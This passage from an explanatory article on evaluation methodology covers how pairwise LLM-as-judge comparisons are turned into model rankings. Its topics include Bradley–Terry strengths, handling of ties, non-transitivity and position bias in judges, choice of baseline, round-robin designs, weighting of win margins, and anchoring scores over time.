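| A beats C | 60% | 70% |

The ranking A, B, C looks reasonable and doesn't show that every prediction is 10 points off. With 100 comparisons per pair, chance would typically produce errors of about 5 points, so one number per model may not describe these results well.

The ranking model accounts for the strength of each opponent. Suppose X wins 70% of its comparisons, all against a weak model, and Y wins 50%, all against a strong one. X has the higher raw win rate. But if the strong model beats the weak one 80% of the time, the strong model scores 1.39 higher on the log-odds scale. Y's score equals the strong model's, while X's is only 0.85 above the weak model's, so Y ranks higher and should beat X about 63% of the time.

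This correction affects the order only when models have faced different opponents. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for LLM judges, points out that if every pair meets equally often, Bradley–Terry gives the same order as counting wins. Bradley–Terry also can't rank two groups of models against each other if no model in one group has been compared with a model in the other. And a model that wins every comparison would get an infinite strength. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people compare browser games built by coding agents, prevents this with a penalty on large strengths.

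### How ties enter the ranking

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties. The usual solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) does. *3D GameDev Arena* treats "both bad" votes the same way.

Suppose A beats B 40 times, loses 10 times and ties 50 times. If each tie counts as half a win, A has 65% of the points and leads by 0.62 in strength. If the evaluator drops the ties, A has 80% and leads by 1.39. A is ahead of B either way, but whether it ranks above a third model that rarely ties could depend on the method. Tang and colleagues found that draws mostly reflect easy questions, which is a reason to drop them, or at least to try both methods. A third option is an ordered-response model, which gives ties their own probability.

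The number of ties can also depend on the judge's instructions. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. When the judge had to give a verdict without reasoning and without several of its other instructions, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. GPT-4.1 mini's overall score fell by 4 points out of 100, although the winner reversed on only 4% of prompts.

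Repeating the original set-up unchanged altered the outcome on 21% of prompts but moved the overall score by only about a point, because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. Even a shift that small can change the ranking when models are close. In three identical runs, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th on a leaderboard of 28 models.

### Sorting and the need for transitivity

Sorting saves calls by skipping comparisons whose results seem to follow from earlier ones. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C, a sorting method puts A above C without comparing them. The number of comparisons grows roughly as n log n instead of n². PairS, the sorting method from Liu and colleagues, typically needed about 30% as many comparisons to match human ratings as well as an Elo ranking built from random pairs.

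One wrong verdict can put an answer in the wrong part of the list, with no later comparison to correct it. PairS can guard against this by keeping several possible orders. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge, this raised the correlation with human ratings of summary coherence from 0.35 to 0.42. It made no difference with GPT-4-turbo, whose choices were already consistent enough for simple sorting. Keeping more orders also takes more comparisons, up to nearly as many as comparing every pair.

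Sorting relies on transitivity. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judges, compared three models' answers in pairs. Each judge saw every pair four times, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

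Three results, each a win, a loss or a tie, can combine in 27 ways, and 14 of these break transitivity. Only two are true cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The other 12 involve ties. The table shows how often the results broke transitivity, first with the tie rule and then without it.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
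|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One clearly better, two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two close, one clearly worse | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

True cycles were therefore rare, and many of the other violations may be harmless. Suppose a perfectly consistent Bradley–Terry judge prefers A to B and B to C, each with probability 0.52. The judge would then prefer A to C with probability 0.54. Under the tie rule, these become two ties and a win, which counts as a violation.

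Position bias explains most of the rest. When the three models were close, GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 68 instructions. On 67 of these, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its preferences. Xu and colleagues also suspect that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs, as in rock-paper-scissors, but the one remaining case is weak evidence for that. Asking the judge to reason first made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of violations from 68 to 153.

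Some reported cycle rates also seem to include position bias. Qian and colleagues report that when eight small judges compared how engaging chat replies were, an average of 44% of all groups of three replies formed a cycle. Random choices would give 25%. Each conversation had six replies, so the rate couldn't exceed 40% if each pair had a single winner. The higher figure is possible only if some pairs had a different winner when the replies were swapped and both results were counted.

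### Why the baseline changes the ranking

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. From these two results, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. GPT-4-Turbo therefore ranks above GPT-4o when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline, even though the two are tied when compared directly.

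The team used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, which produced 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models held the same place in all of them, and two rankings agreed on 61% of places on average. These figures overstate the problem, because when two neighbouring models swap places, both count as changes. Some of the disagreement also comes from chance and badly chosen baselines rather than from intransitive preferences.

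In a round-robin tournament, every model meets every other, so the ranking doesn't depend on one baseline. Xu and colleagues compared rankings of 20 models with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. Of the 190 possible pairs, AlpacaEval's usual ranking, which adjusts for answer length, ordered 17 differently from the human ranking. A round-robin with the same adjustment reduced this to 13. The length adjustment had made a bigger difference, cutting the number from 35 to 17 without any extra calls.

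Because every pair in the tournament met equally often, adding up the wins would have produced the same order as the Bradley–Terry model. The improvement, which the paper credits to the tournament and the model together, must therefore come from the variety of opponents. Averaging over many opponents reduces the influence of one unusual match-up, but it doesn't make the judge's preferences transitive.

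A full round-robin of 20 models takes ten times as many comparisons as judging each model against one fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer comparisons than a round-robin. It compares a new model first with a random opponent and then with the models closest to its estimated strength. A new model on a leaderboard of 20 is compared with about 5 opponents instead of all of them, and the final rankings matched human opinion almost as well as those from the full round-robin.

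### Should a big win count for more?

Suppose A beats B slightly on six questions and loses by a wide margin on four. If every win counts equally, A leads 6 to 4. If a wide win counts three times as much as a slight one, B leads 12 to 6. Any weight above 1.5 puts B ahead, and a weight of exactly 1.5 gives a tie.

Arena-Hard counts a wide win as three slight wins and a tie as half a win. Yorke spaced the five levels equally instead, which makes a wide win worth two slight ones, and reached the same conclusions with both methods. The choice of weight matters most when one model wins more often but the other wins by wider margins.

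Average scores can also disagree with win rates. Suppose A scores 8 and B scores 7 on six questions, while A scores 4 and B scores 8 on the other four. A wins 60% of the questions, but B has the higher average, 7.4 to 6.4. The win rate measures how often a model gives the better answer, while the average measures how good its answers are overall, provided that a point means the same everywhere on the scale.

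*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* argues that win-or-lose data can't reliably identify the better model. In its main example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the other has slightly better style on two others. The second model wins 2 to 1, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2, the first model is far better.

A simple example proves this. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each is better on one. Two developers agree on which model is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Because their direct choices are identical, any method that uses only those choices must recommend the same model to both, which will be wrong for one of them no matter how much data the method uses.

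Bradley–Terry strengths don't solve this, because they measure how reliably people prefer one answer, not how much the difference matters. Removing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous advice would each win almost 100% of comparisons, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large. A judge's probabilities have the same limitation, since a judge can be 99% confident in a preference even when the difference is unimportant. Qian and colleagues found that adding up probabilities instead of whole wins helped when they pooled several judges, but sometimes made a single inconsistent judge's ranking worse.

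In one experiment, labellers put a money value on each preference and also said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed on only three prompts. A method that used the money values picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for a method that used only the choices. The values therefore added useful information, but the choices alone were usually enough. The same labellers gave both the values and the overall verdicts, which may have made the two agree more closely.

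With full-scale training on the labellers' data, the two methods produced models that gave the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% of the time with money values and 51.1% without. Weighting each case by its money value raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. As intended, the model trained on money values did better where the answers differed in substance and worse where they differed in style. It also had a higher win rate on Arena-Hard, 5.9% against 3.8%, though both rates are very low.

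Someone has to choose the weights, which is also a difficulty with the levels of a graded preference. Arena-Hard's weight of three is a convention. Money is less arbitrary than a "5" on a rating scale, but these labellers only stated what they would pay, without having to pay it. The method also divides each labeller's values by their typical spread, which assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall. If one labeller really sees more serious problems than another, that adjustment hides the difference.

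A plain win rate also has weights, since it counts every win equally. Equal weights are reasonable when the questions are similar in importance, but poor when a few mistakes could hurt someone. An evaluator can calculate the result with several sets of weights and see whether the order changes. If it does, the models have different strengths, and the choice depends on what the person making it cares about.

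### Pass marks and progress over time

A ranking always has a winner, even if every model on it gives dangerous advice. Bradley–Terry strengths have no natural zero, so no particular strength means "good enough". A pass mark needs scores anchored to a fixed standard, such as a rubric, and a check that the judge applies that standard. Huang and Zhou's judge, for example, let almost every paper through.

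Direct choices can work like a pass mark if the judge compares each answer with one that is only just acceptable. But someone then has to write or select a borderline answer for every question, and that answer, rather than the rubric, sets the standard.

Anchored scores also allow comparisons over time without reusing the old answers. An evaluator can score a new model's answers and compare the average with last year's stored average. On a 70-question test, this takes 70 calls. The same comparison is unreliable in a ranking whose models keep changing. Lin and Lensenmayer note that an Elo rating of 1200 today may not mean what it meant six months ago, because the models that define the scale have changed.

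Their own benchmark solves this with comparisons, but it has to keep old answers and reuse them every time. It compares each new translation model with the same 20 reference models on 70 passages, which takes 1,400 calls. The software fits the new model's strength together with the stored results for the reference models and leaves out other new models, so one new model can't change another's score.

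The score, from 0 to 10, shows how a model compares with the 20 references, not whether its translations are acceptable. The strongest reference already scores 9.94, so all better models must fit between 9.94 and 10. When new models become too strong for the set to separate them, the developers have to choose new references, and scores from the old and new sets are not directly comparable. A rubric also stops separating models once every answer earns full marks.

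Both methods also need the judge to stay the same, because a judge's severity can shift between versions, as Sunkavalli found. If the provider withdraws the old judge, the evaluator has to rescore at least a sample of the old answers to measure the shift. With the frozen set, the new judge also has to repeat the comparisons among the 20 reference models, which is 190 pairs on each of the 70 passages, or 13,300 calls.
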